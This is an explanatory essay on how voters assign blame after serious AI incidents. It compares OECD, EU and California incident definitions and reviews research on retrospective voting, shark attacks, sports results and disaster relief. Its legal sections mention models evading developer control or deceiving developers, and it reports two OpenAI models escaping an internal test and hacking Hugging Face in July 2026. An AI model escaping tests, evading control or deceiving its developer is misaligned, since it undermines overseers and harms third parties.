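# How Democratic Publics Will Assign Blame After a Serious AI Incident

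## Whom can voters punish after an AI incident, and by what means?

Retrospective voting is voting for or against the people in office based on how things went while they governed. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, first through the economy and later through floods, droughts and other disasters. Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) are a new kind of case. AI systems write software, drive cars, screen welfare claims and advise patients, and some of their failures kill people or do great damage. Voters angry about such harm may blame the company that built the system, the agency that should have supervised it, or the incumbent, meaning the person or party that holds office when the harm happens or at the next election. A company or government that expects to be punished for an incident has more reason to prevent one.

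### What counts as a serious AI incident

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates legally protected rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if someone dies or suffers serious harm to health, if the disruption of infrastructure is both serious and irreversible, or if the harm to rights, property, communities or the environment is serious. An event that could plausibly have caused harm but did not, such as a near miss, is a hazard.

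Some of Perset and Aranda's clarifications broaden what counts as an AI incident. Building a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Use includes misuse, whether deliberate or not. Small incidents can add up to a serious one. They let each jurisdiction set its own threshold for seriousness, and the European Union and California have set very different ones.

The EU's AI Act has a list close to the OECD's, since the OECD's experts worked partly from the EU's draft. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. On paper, any such breach is enough, because the definition does not require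 it to be serious. The article also includes public authorities among the bodies that can develop or use an AI system, so the definition covers governments' own AI systems.

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before that duty applies.

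California's law is much narrower. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53, covers only "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central term, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. That term covers

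- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Amendments to SB 53 limited some of these categories to cases of actual harm, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The effect became clear in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event fell below the law's threshold. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that EU law did require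 a report.

Neither law guarantees that voters will hear of an incident. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027. Article 73 requires reports to authorities but does not require anyone to publish them. Voters therefore depend on victims, journalists, leakers or the company itself to learn that something happened and whose model was involved.

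### Five kinds of incident

Blame depends more on who controlled the system when it did the damage, and on whether the damage came all at once, than on the size and type of harm. Legal definitions sort events by the latter. Five kinds of incident differ in who had control and how suddenly the damage came.

A failure in the developer's own testing happens while the company is still training or evaluating the model. Nobody else controls the model, and the public may not know it exists. Misuse by a third party adds a human culprit, such as a criminal who gets a chatbot's help with a poison, and the developer's share of the blame depends on what its safeguards could have stopped. Harm from a product on sale arises in ordinary use, as when a medical tool misreads scans. A deployer, the company or public body that uses the system, often stands between the developer and the victim, and a hospital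 that ignored the instructions may be more to blame than the firm that wrote the software.

When a government's own system causes harm, the state is the deployer, as when a benefits office's software accuses honest claimants of fraud. Slow, diffuse harm, such as job loss, doesn't happen at a single time or place. It affects thousands of people to varying degrees over several years, and hardly any of them can show that they lost their job because of AI rather than a recession or a bad manager.

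The three official texts treat these kinds very unevenly.

| Kind of incident | OECD definition | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in the developer's own testing | Counts if harm results; a near miss is a hazard | The duty in Article 73 concerns systems already on the market | Counts if loss of control causes injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
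| Misuse by a third party | Counts, whether or not the user meant harm | No explicit mention, though "indirectly leads to" may reach it | Counts for help with mass-casualty weapons above the threshold; a cyberattack under close human direction falls outside |
| Harm from a product on sale | Counts | Counts, and is the main case for reporting | Counts only for frontier models |
| Harm from a government's own system | Counts | Counts; a public body can be provider or deployer | Counts only for frontier models; lawful federal activity is outside "catastrophic risk" |
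| Slow diffuse harm | A series of small incidents can add up to a serious one | Counts only where it involves one of the listed harms, such as a breach of rights law | Falls outside "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident |

Job loss fits poorly under all of these definitions of an AI incident. Even the OECD's covers it only as a breach of labour rights or "harm to communities", and a lawful redundancy breaches no labour rights. But voters need not use these definitions, and a wave of layoffs that no regulator would log as an incident may move more votes than a laboratory accident that regulators investigate.

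### Three targets

Voters can directly punish only incumbents, and elections are a blunt way to do it. They come every few years, and each voter has one vote for each office, which has to reflect their judgement on prices, wars, schools and much else besides AI. Sometimes the person they blame is no longer on the ballot. For example, a US president in a second term cannot run again, so voters who want to punish the president must vote against the party's candidates instead. In a parliamentary system, colleagues who fear for their seats may respond to the polls by removing a prime minister before an election. In either system, voters need some idea of which party or office had the power to act, which political scientists call clarity of responsibility.

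Regulators are not elected, so voters have to punish them through politicians, who can dismiss an agency's leaders, cut its budget, transfer its powers or abolish it. After an AI incident, it may be hard to find an agency that had much power to lose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the approach behind California's SB 53, which has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but it does not require the office's approval before a model is released. Voters who blamed the office for not stopping a dangerous model would therefore be blaming it for not using a power it lacked.

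Developers face several kinds of punishment. Injured people can sue, and in the United States a jury often decides whether the company pays. Unlike an electorate, a jury is a small group that hears evidence on a single case, under instructions about what counts as proof. Customers can leave, which is easy for someone who pays for a chatbot but nearly impossible for a patient whose hospital has built the model into its scanners. In about half of US states, citizens can also put a law to a popular vote, which lets them act against an industry without the legislature.

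The public can also demand regulation, which again depends on politicians. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. It urged them to ensure full enforcement of the AI Act, including every step the law allows after the European Commission's questions to AI companies, from evaluations of their models to fines and removal from the market. A politician who takes up such demands can be a target of public anger, but also decides who else it is directed at. An incumbent can lose votes over an incident, or win some by pursuing the company.

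### Sanctioning and selection

V. O. Key's *The Responsible Electorate* (1966) supplied the classic evidence that voters judge governments on their past, even though only the future is still open to choice. Key used polls from US presidential elections between 1936 and 1960 to compare people who stuck with their party and people who switched, and found that switchers tended to move towards the party whose record and policies they approved of. The evidence has a known weakness, since people may adjust their stated opinions to suit a vote they have already decided on. Later theorists gave two accounts of what such voting achieves.

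On one account, called sanctioning, the threat of removal disciplines officials. John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986) models this formally. An official knows how favourable conditions are and chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the result, u = a × θ, where a is effort and θ is high in good times and low in bad ones. They re-elect the official only if u reaches a standard K, which requires effort of K/θ. If effort a lowers the official's payoff by a, and staying in office is worth B, the official will work only when K/θ is no greater than B, that is, when θ is at least K/B. In worse conditions the official makes no effort. If voters set K too low, officials can win re-election with little effort, but raising it makes them give up more often.

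Voters in this model sometimes remove an official who was merely unlucky. This is reasonable, because they cannot tell bad luck from neglect, and if they excused bad luck, every negligent official could claim it. But if voters are sure to remove a government after a serious AI incident, however well it responds, the government has no electoral reason to handle the aftermath well. It still has an electoral reason to make an incident less likely.

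On the other account, selection, voters use the record to judge which politician would govern better. Suppose they think their government is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that the chance of a serious AI incident in one term is 5 per cent under a careful government and 10 per cent under a careless one. After an incident, the probability that their government is careful falls from 50 to about 33 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.15). Voters learn almost nothing from a term without an incident, which raises the probability only to about 51 per cent. If the chance of an incident is 5 per cent under either government, because the model came from abroad and no domestic rule could have affected it, an incident should not change voters' estimate.

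In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, James Fearon (1999) argued that selection tends to drive out sanctioning. In Ferejohn's model, politicians are all alike, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat. Once politicians differ even slightly, voters' best choice on election day is the better candidate, whatever they threatened earlier, and officials can foresee this. Fearon also pointed to public attitudes that fit selection better, such as support for term limits. Voters who relied on the threat of removal would be unlikely to support a rule that ends it in an official's last term.

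The sanctioning and selection accounts are hard to tell apart in election results, since both predict that governments lose votes when things go badly. They differ on the challenger, who hardly matters under sanctioning but matters a great deal under selection. If voters are selecting, an incumbent who fought for strict AI rules and faces an opponent who voted them down might lose no votes after an incident, or even gain some.

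### From harm to vote

Commentary often conflates the four steps between an AI incident and a lost election. If a hospital's AI system sends home patients who are having heart attacks, a voter first forms a view of what caused the deaths, perhaps a flaw in the model. The voter then blames someone, which is a moral judgement and need not follow the causal one. A voter who thinks the model failed may still hold the hospital's managers responsible because they dismissed the nurses who would have noticed. The third step is to want a policy, such as compulsory testing of medical AI. The fourth is to vote differently.

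People may want strict rules for the AI industry without blaming it for anything in particular, and people who blame the government for an incident may still vote for it because they trust it on taxes or because the opposition has promised the same rules. Many of those who blame the government never supported it. If 60 voters in every 100 blame it for an incident and 45 of those voted against it last time, at most 15 have a vote to withdraw. Dislike of the governing party can also come first and lead people to blame it for the incident.

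Surveys and experiments mostly measure people's judgements of cause, blame and policy, while election returns record only the vote, not the reasons for it. If a poll finds that four-fifths of the public blame an AI company, the government could still lose heavily, win comfortably, or face an election in which hardly anyone has AI in mind.

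## Do voters punish governments for events they did not cause?

Election results do not show why people voted as they did, so political scientists study how carefully voters assign blame by looking at exogenous shocks, which are harmful events that the government did not cause. If voters turn against a government after a drought, for example, they cannot be punishing it for having caused the drought. A government may have had as little to do with the failure of a foreign company's AI model as with the weather.

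Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), which grew out of a paper they presented in 2002, that people who are suffering vote against the incumbent whether or not the incumbent could have caused, prevented or eased the harm. They called this blind retrospection. Ferejohn's model could justify some of it, because voters in the model see only results and cannot tell bad luck from neglect, but everyone can see a drought. Achen and Bartels reasoned that voters who punish a government for a drought mistake bad luck for poor performance, which makes elections worse at both disciplining and choosing politicians.

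For their broadest evidence, Achen and Bartels compared how US states voted for president over the twentieth century with how dry or wet those states had been, reasoning that droughts and floods cause real hardship, especially in farming areas. Voters in states with extreme weather usually turned against the president's party, though the effect varied greatly between elections. They estimate that Al Gore, the candidate of the president's party, lost 2.8 million votes in 2000 because of dry and wet weather. They found no backlash after locust plagues or the 1918 influenza pandemic.

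### The New Jersey shark attacks of 1916

The best-known evidence comes from a much smaller event, a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. Two died at the beach towns of Beach Haven and Spring Lake, and two in a river at Matawan. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, and the deaths made news abroad. Holidaymakers stayed away, leaving about three-quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts empty in high season. Some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson, who was seeking re-election that November, for not solving the problem.

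Achen and Bartels compared the four counties that lived off beach tourism with the rest of the state. They used a regression to adjust for Wilson's 1912 vote in each county and for the counties around Jersey City, where party bosses and immigrant voters had turned against him since 1912. They left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had already opposed Wilson in 1912, which made that year a poor baseline there. In the remaining 20 counties, they estimated that Wilson did 3.2 percentage points worse on the shore than elsewhere. Within Ocean County, the gap between beach towns and towns a few miles inland was about 13 points.

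Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, first tested whether shark attacks had reduced the vote for the president's party elsewhere. They matched all 97 fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 to county returns in presidential elections. To remove statewide swings, they compared the change in the vote in each county with an attack to the change in other counties of the same state at the same election. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote for the president's party by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

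They ran ten versions of this test. Some counted only attacks in an election year, some counted only attacks under a president seeking another term, and some treated every coastal county in the state as affected. Six versions showed a loss and four showed a gain, all smaller than one point. Only one result was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If shark attacks had no effect and the tests were independent, ten tests would produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time.

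Fowler and Hall then reran the New Jersey county analysis in 396 ways, varying which counties they treated as affected, which they treated as having party machines, and which single county they dropped. The result was no longer significant in 74 per cent of these versions. They also found an apparent mistake in the town analysis. Achen and Bartels had dropped the borough of Seaside Park because they believed it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall found that its boundaries had not changed, and putting it back more than halved the gap between beach and inland towns.

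Their last test compared coastal counties with inland ones in 593 state elections without a recent fatal attack, where the method should have found no effect. In 32 per cent of these elections, the gap was at least as large as New Jersey's, in one direction or the other. The gap was statistically significant in 27 per cent, whereas a sound test would produce such false positives only 5 per cent of the time. Neighbouring coastal counties often swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks, so four of them are not four independent pieces of evidence.

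Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they never claimed that shark attacks in general move votes. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they caused heavy economic losses and people explicitly blamed the president, which is rarely true of other attacks. They also reran the county analysis with other controls, such as how urban each county was and what share of its residents were immigrants, and the president's estimated vote loss in the shore counties stayed above three points.

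Achen and Bartels gave their most detailed answer about Seaside Park. Until 1913, the neighboring land that became the borough of Seaside Heights legally belonged to a mainland township. But that township's only polling place was two train rides and more than 11 miles away, and no road bridge reached the Seaside Park area until October 1914. They concluded that the residents must have voted in Seaside Park, where they already collected their post and sent their children to school. When Seaside Heights became a borough in 1913, turnout in Seaside Park fell and its Democratic share rose by 10 points, which fits the departure of a mostly Republican group of voters. On this evidence, the 1912 and 1916 figures for Seaside Park describe different electorates, and Achen and Bartels were right to drop it.

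| Comparison | Analysis by | Change in the incumbent's vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Four New Jersey shore counties against 16 others | Achen and Bartels, original | −3.2 |
| The same, with other controls for cities and immigrants | Achen and Bartels, reply | −3.2 to −3.5 |
| Only the two counties with attacks | Fowler and Hall | −2.8, not significant |
| All New Jersey counties on the coastline | Fowler and Hall | −2.1, not significant |
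| Beach against inland towns, Ocean County, without Seaside Park | Achen and Bartels, original, as reproduced by Fowler and Hall | −12.8 |
| The same, with Seaside Park | Fowler and Hall | −5.6, not significant |
| Beach against inland towns, all four shore counties | Fowler and Hall | +0.4, not significant |
| Counties with fatal attacks, whole country, 1872–2012 | Fowler and Hall | −0.5, not significant |

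Achen and Bartels are right about Seaside Park, but this gives their argument only limited support. Their Ocean County comparison uses 14 small towns and does not explain why beach towns across the four shore counties did not turn against Wilson. They questioned how Fowler and Hall sorted the towns in the other three counties but offered no analysis of their own.

Fowler and Hall applied Achen and Bartels's method to elections without sharks, and it raised false alarms in a quarter of them. Achen and Bartels objected that Fowler and Hall had named no other cause for the swing on the Jersey Shore. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back*, thought this objection missed the point, because a method with that many false alarms gives weak evidence in any one election, even if nobody knows what else happened there. He judged the New Jersey data consistent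 with both no effect and the effect Achen and Bartels described.

The dispute over shark attacks ended with both sides agreeing that an ordinary attack does not lose an incumbent votes. The remaining claim is that voters punish incumbents only when people suffer real losses and someone blames the government for them. Achen and Bartels think the need for blame explains why some disasters do not affect the vote. Fowler and Hall objected that Achen and Bartels had criticised voters for reacting to sharks and drought and then for not reacting to locusts and influenza. If either response counts as a failure, no result could have counted in the voters' favour.

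### College football

College football is a cleaner test than shark attacks, because the result of a game has nothing to do with how well a senator governs. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that the incumbent party gained about 1.6 percentage points in elections for president, governor and senator when the local college team had won in the ten days before the vote. The outcome of a close game is partly luck, so it should not be correlated with other things that affect votes.

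Fowler and Montagnes, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, explain why they doubted the 2010 finding that college football games affect votes, though they admired the study's design. The study had little statistical power, and a finding of no effect would probably never have been published. Nobody could rerun the past 50 years of games and elections, so in 2015 they tested other predictions that should hold if football affected votes. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and where the incumbent is running again, and professional games should matter too. None of these predictions held, and they concluded that the 2010 result was most likely a fluke.

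Malhotra and Mo then joined Graham and Huber to test the finding again with added data and an analysis plan registered in advance. Their paper, *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, also retested Achen and Bartels's work on droughts and floods and an earlier paper on tornadoes. Each of the three studies replicated "well in some areas and poorly in others". The football estimates shrank but mostly kept the expected sign, which the team took as broad support for the original claim.

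Fowler and Montagnes drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They argued that the estimates had kept their sign largely because the data still included the original elections. In the new elections alone, most estimates had the opposite sign. They also ran simulations and found that if the 2010 effect were real, the evidence would very probably have grown stronger with more data, but it had weakened. They interpreted the drought, flood and tornado results the same way, as false positives or overestimates.

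In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), the replicators conceded that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested, but argued that their critics had misclassified which elections were new and given too much weight to repeated tests of one hypothesis. Neither side now defends an effect as large as the original one.

Work in other settings mostly suggests small effects or none. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched sports results to candidates' votes in Irish general elections since 1922 and local elections since 1942, and found that match results did not swing the vote. In ECPR's *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, they suggest that Irish voters know their politicians well enough not to rely on mood. In the United States, Busby and Druckman, in *Football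 and Public Opinion*, repeated an experiment in which the result of a college game had changed people's approval of the president. Only some of the original effects reappeared, and approval is easier to shift than a vote.

If voters do not punish governments for football losses, they are unlikely to punish them for everything that spoils their mood. Voters' reactions to droughts are harder to interpret, because a government's actions affect how badly a drought hurts people.

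### What a shock can reveal

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) showed that voters may vote a government out because of a hurricane even if they do not blame it for the hurricane. Suppose some governments maintain levees and emergency services well and others let them decay. Voters cannot tell the difference in a calm year, but when a hurricane comes, they learn from the damage which kind of government they have.

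One starting point is a simple model in which the result voters live with is g = θ − ω + ε, where θ is the quality of the government, ω is the size of the disaster and ε is random noise. Voters can see g and ω. If a disaster lowers results by one unit, voters lower the standard for re-election by one unit, and the government's chances do not change. Critics who treat any punishment after a disaster as irrational at least implicitly assume this model.

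The model assumes that a disaster worsens results by the same amount under good and bad governments. Ashworth and colleagues drop that assumption. In their terms, a disaster amplifies the effect of quality if the gap in results between good and bad governments is wider in a large disaster than in a small one, as with the levees, and mutes the effect if the gap is narrower. If good governments are better at attracting investment, but a disaster stops investment whoever is in office, voters learn less about their government in a disaster year than in a normal one.

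A small calculation shows how far beliefs can move. A voter thinks that the government is competent with probability 0.6. An event arrives that the government did not cause, such as a cyberattack by criminals abroad using an AI model. Serious harm follows with probability 0.2 if the government is competent, because hospitals have tested backups, and 0.5 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, after serious harm the probability that the government is competent is

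(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

If the opposition's candidate has a 0.5 chance of being competent, the voter would have re-elected the government without the attack but votes it out after serious harm. If the attack does little harm, the voter's estimate of the probability that the government is competent rises from 0.6 to 0.48 / 0.68, or about 0.71. If serious harm was equally likely under either kind of government, the estimate stays at 0.6 and the voter still re-elects the government.

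The harm must differ between good and bad governments, but the voter need not think the government caused the event. A voter who reasons well can still misjudge a government. In this example, a competent government suffers serious harm one time in five and then loses office through bad luck.

The effect of a shock also depends on whether the incumbent was ahead. Suppose the same voter had started with only 0.4 confidence in the government and would have voted it out. If the attack then does little harm, confidence rises to 0.32 / 0.62, or about 0.52, just enough to re-elect it. Ashworth and colleagues prove more generally that an amplifying disaster tends to hurt incumbents who were ahead and help those who were behind, while a muting one does the reverse. Blind retrospection implies that both kinds of incumbent lose votes. An average loss across all incumbents is therefore consistent with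 both explanations, and most of the studies that made voters look irrational relied on such an average.

The theory can explain a loss, a gain or no change in a government's vote, depending on beliefs that researchers seldom measure, so it risks fitting any result as easily as blind retrospection does. Ashworth and colleagues accept that researchers need more than the election result, such as information about what voters believed beforehand or how a government's quality affects the damage. The theory also requires voters to know roughly how much harm a competent government would have failed to prevent. People on a hurricane coast can compare decades of storms, but no country has similar experience of AI incidents.

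Surveys can show more directly what voters learn from a disaster. Elia, Sundström and Dawson (2025), in *Climate Shocks, Gender, and Incumbency Punishment*, asked South Africans to judge a fictional ward councillor, varying whether a drought had struck and what the councillor had done about it. Respondents gave credit for securing relief funds, and women councillors gained more from success than men did. These results fit the idea that voters use a drought to learn about the person in office. But voters in real elections may look only at the response. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that US voters rewarded relief spending but not spending on preparedness.

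### From shark attack to policy failure

A voter who reasons as Ashworth and colleagues describe would treat an AI incident like a shark attack if the harm was about as likely under a good government as under a bad one, and like a policy failure if it was much more likely under a bad one. The five kinds of incident differ widely in how much the quality of government affects the likelihood of harm.

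Harm from a government's own system is almost purely a policy failure. Officials chose the software, decided how much to check its results, and could have switched it off. If a wave of false fraud accusations has a 0.1 chance of happening under a competent government and 0.4 under an incompetent one, the wave lowers a voter's confidence that the government is competent from 0.6 to about 0.27. Voters who learn what happened can react to it without blind anger.

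When a product on sale fails, how much voters can learn about their government depends on what regulators could have done. They can learn more from a faulty medical AI if a government agency had to approve it than if no agency had the power to check it before sale. Even without that power, voters may learn something if the government could have created it and refused. A state that relies on companies' own assessments, as California does under SB 53, has less control over any single failure, but it chose that arrangement.

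An AI incident caused by a third party's misuse is the closest parallel to a hurricane. The government did not create the malware or the pathogen, but a competent one would have kept hospitals running and caught the outbreak early. Voters can judge a government by the damage when preparation would have reduced it. But if a pathogen overwhelmed every health system in the world, voters would learn little about any one of them.

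A failure in the developer's own testing is more like the shark attack, especially for voters in countries that did not host the company. If the chance of harm was 4 per cent under a competent government and 5 per cent under an incompetent one, a voter's confidence that the government is competent falls only from 0.6 to about 0.55. Many such failures also meet neither of Achen and Bartels's two conditions, because they cause no widespread losses and nobody blames the government. The July 2026 escape of two OpenAI models hurt another AI company, not a region's livelihood. An escape that shut down a power grid would cause widespread losses at once, and opposition politicians could be counted on to blame the government.

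Slow, diffuse harm is hard to place on this scale because a government cannot stop AI from replacing clerks or translators across the world, but its taxes, retraining schemes and rules affect how many people lose work and how badly they fare. A careful voter would compare the country with its neighbours, which have access to the same models. Few people have the figures to do that, but anyone can notice that a relative has lost a job. Achen and Bartels argued that voters in the Great Depression rewarded and punished incumbents for economic swings that had little to do with their policies. Layoffs from AI would resemble those swings more than four deaths from shark attacks, and blind retrospection, if it exists, could move the most votes after such layoffs.

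## Do voters reward prevention, or only the response?

Prevention, which the disaster literature calls preparedness, means spending or rules that lower the chance or size of a harm before it happens. Relief means help and compensation afterwards. If voters reward only relief, a government gains no votes by averting an AI incident but can gain them by responding well to one it failed to avert.

### What Healy and Malhotra found

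The main evidence that voters reward relief but not preparedness comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined records of federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to repair homes. Preparedness included flood control works, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. Their regression had county and year fixed effects, so it compared each county with itself at other elections, after removing the national swing in each year.

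When a county's relief spending over the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Even at the top of the estimate's 95 per cent range, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party only about 0.1 points.

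Healy and Malhotra found that counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more disaster relief. They controlled for past votes, but presidents may still have sent money to places where they already expected to gain votes.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of damage in total. When a county's preparedness spending over two presidential terms rose by 1 per cent, damage in the next term fell by about 0.105 per cent. Nationally, damage averaged $47 billion per term, and two terms of preparedness spending averaged $670 million. An extra $6.7 million of spending therefore prevented about $49.4 million of damage in a single term, or $7.37 per dollar. The total is higher because levees keep working after that term. It assumes that they wear out by 6 per cent a year and discounts later savings by 4 per cent a year.

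These figures are rough, since the standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one term. They are also averages, so the next project may save less if the government has already built the most urgent ones. But the federal government probably had good projects left to fund, because between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

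### Why an averted AI incident might win no votes

Healy and Malhotra listed five possible reasons why voters ignore preparedness, but could test only some of them. To see how each would apply to AI, suppose a government requires developers to test new models before release. The tests show that one model would help criminals break into hospital networks, the developer fixes it, and no hospital goes offline.

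Voters may prefer private benefits, such as relief cheques, to public ones, such as levees. The data partly support this explanation, because direct payments to individuals won votes and relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, won none. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness given as a private benefit, since only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals. In the hospital case, the testing rule makes every patient slightly safer but gives no one a private benefit, so the government should expect no votes for it.

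Prevention is also hard to see. Healy and Malhotra found that voters responded no more to large preparedness projects than to small ones, but they had no data on news coverage, which probably matters more than size. They contrasted natural disasters with airport security, which every passenger sees and which the US government spent heavily on after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few people would hear about a flaw that an AI company found and fixed during testing. The government could announce it, but the developer might deny that the model had been dangerous.

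A levee may not face a serious flood until the officials who funded it have left office, so voters may not know whom to thank. Healy and Malhotra tested whether this delay matters by separating out projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45 per cent of preparedness spending. These projects reduced later damage about as much as other projects did and won no votes either. The test is incomplete, because a levee finished in one term may not face a flood until the next. Timing should matter less for AI, since developers release new models every few months and a testing rule could avert harm within the same term.

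Voters may fail to reward prevention because they cannot see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra did not test this explanation, but it is probably the most important one for AI. After a storm, people can see how high the water rose against a levee, but an attack on hospitals that never happened leaves nothing to see. Even a careful voter can learn little from a term without an incident. A rule protecting hospitals would look most valuable if hospitals went offline in a similar country without one.

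Finally, voters may fail to reward prevention because they are shortsighted. Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and concluded that shortsightedness was probably not the reason. But their comparison tests how well voters remember past spending, while preparedness also requires them to value future safety. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The most patient people gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient. A testing rule for AI would also require patience, because it delays useful products now to avoid a harm that may never come.

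### Credit for the response

Besides relief spending, voters also seem to notice who asked for help and who refused it. In the United States, a governor who wants federal disaster aid must ask the president to declare a disaster, and the president alone decides. Gasper and Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), used this procedure to study county votes for governors and presidents between 1970 and 2006, looking at the six months before each election.

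| Event before the election | Change in the governor's vote, in percentage points | Change in the vote for the president's party, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Storm damage of $20,000 per 10,000 residents | −1.3 | −0.25 |
| President declares a disaster in the county | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| President refuses the state's request | +2.7 | −0.9 |

When a president refused a governor's request for a declaration, no federal money arrived, but voters apparently still credited the governor for asking and blamed the president for refusing. Governors gained more votes from a declaration than they lost from the damage in every case in the data, and presidents usually did too.

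The results for governors are less secure than they look. A refusal covers a whole state, so there are far fewer separate cases than counties. In Gasper and Reeves's supplementary analysis, governors lost votes after declarations when they ran in a presidential election year. Healy and Malhotra, using different years and a different measure, found no significant reward for governors from federal relief.

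Relief did much less to make up for bad weather in India. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) covers 21,532 contests in state elections between 1977 and 1999. Most Indians depended on farming, and the best monsoon for crops was about one standard deviation wetter than average. The ruling coalition lost more than 3 percentage points of the vote for each standard deviation that rainfall differed from this optimum. A government that raised disaster spending by the average amount won back about half a point, or one-seventh of the loss.

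Cole and colleagues could measure relief only for whole states, so they could not tell whether it reached the worst-hit districts. They also could not separate credit for relief from credit for general competence, since a government that delivers aid well may do other things well too. But Indian voters responded only to rain and relief in the last growing season before an election, and a reputation for competence should have lasted longer.

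German voters rewarded flood relief for longer. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded towns across eastern Germany, seven weeks before a federal election that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder seemed likely to lose, according to *Das Wetter ist politisch*, a study of Germany's 2021 floods. The government sent more than 40,000 soldiers and spent over €7 billion on aid, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Elections after the flood*. Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), estimate that the response raised the vote for Schröder's SPD by 7 points in the affected areas. A quarter of the gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009. They treat these figures as an upper bound on the votes a policy can win, because the aid was unusually large, well targeted and close to the election.

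Hurricane Katrina suggests that relief money cannot always make up for a poor initial response. After the storm flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters had already formed their opinion from news coverage of the botched rescue. The losses prove little by themselves, because Katrina was far from the only issue in those elections, but the explanation fits the wider literature. Oliver and Reeves (2015) reviewed that literature in *The Politics of Disaster Relief* and concluded that citizens reward relief and punish slow or ineffective responses, however well prepared the government was.

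*Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences*, a 2025 CESifo working paper by Choi, Noy and Sedai, casts doubt on how much voters judge the response at all. It analysed US counties in presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. Severe disasters lost the president's party votes, mainly because people switched to the opposition. Disaster declarations recovered much of the loss, particularly in politically aligned urban areas. When Choi and colleagues broke the results down by category, partisan alignment consistently explained how voters reacted, but a declaration alone did not. Some of what earlier researchers interpreted as gratitude for aid may therefore be party loyalty.

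### Support for prevention when people know about it

Support for prevention is high when researchers ask voters about it, even though voters fail to reward preparedness in elections. Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' priorities from election results rather than by asking them, so their finding does not prove that voters dislike preparedness.

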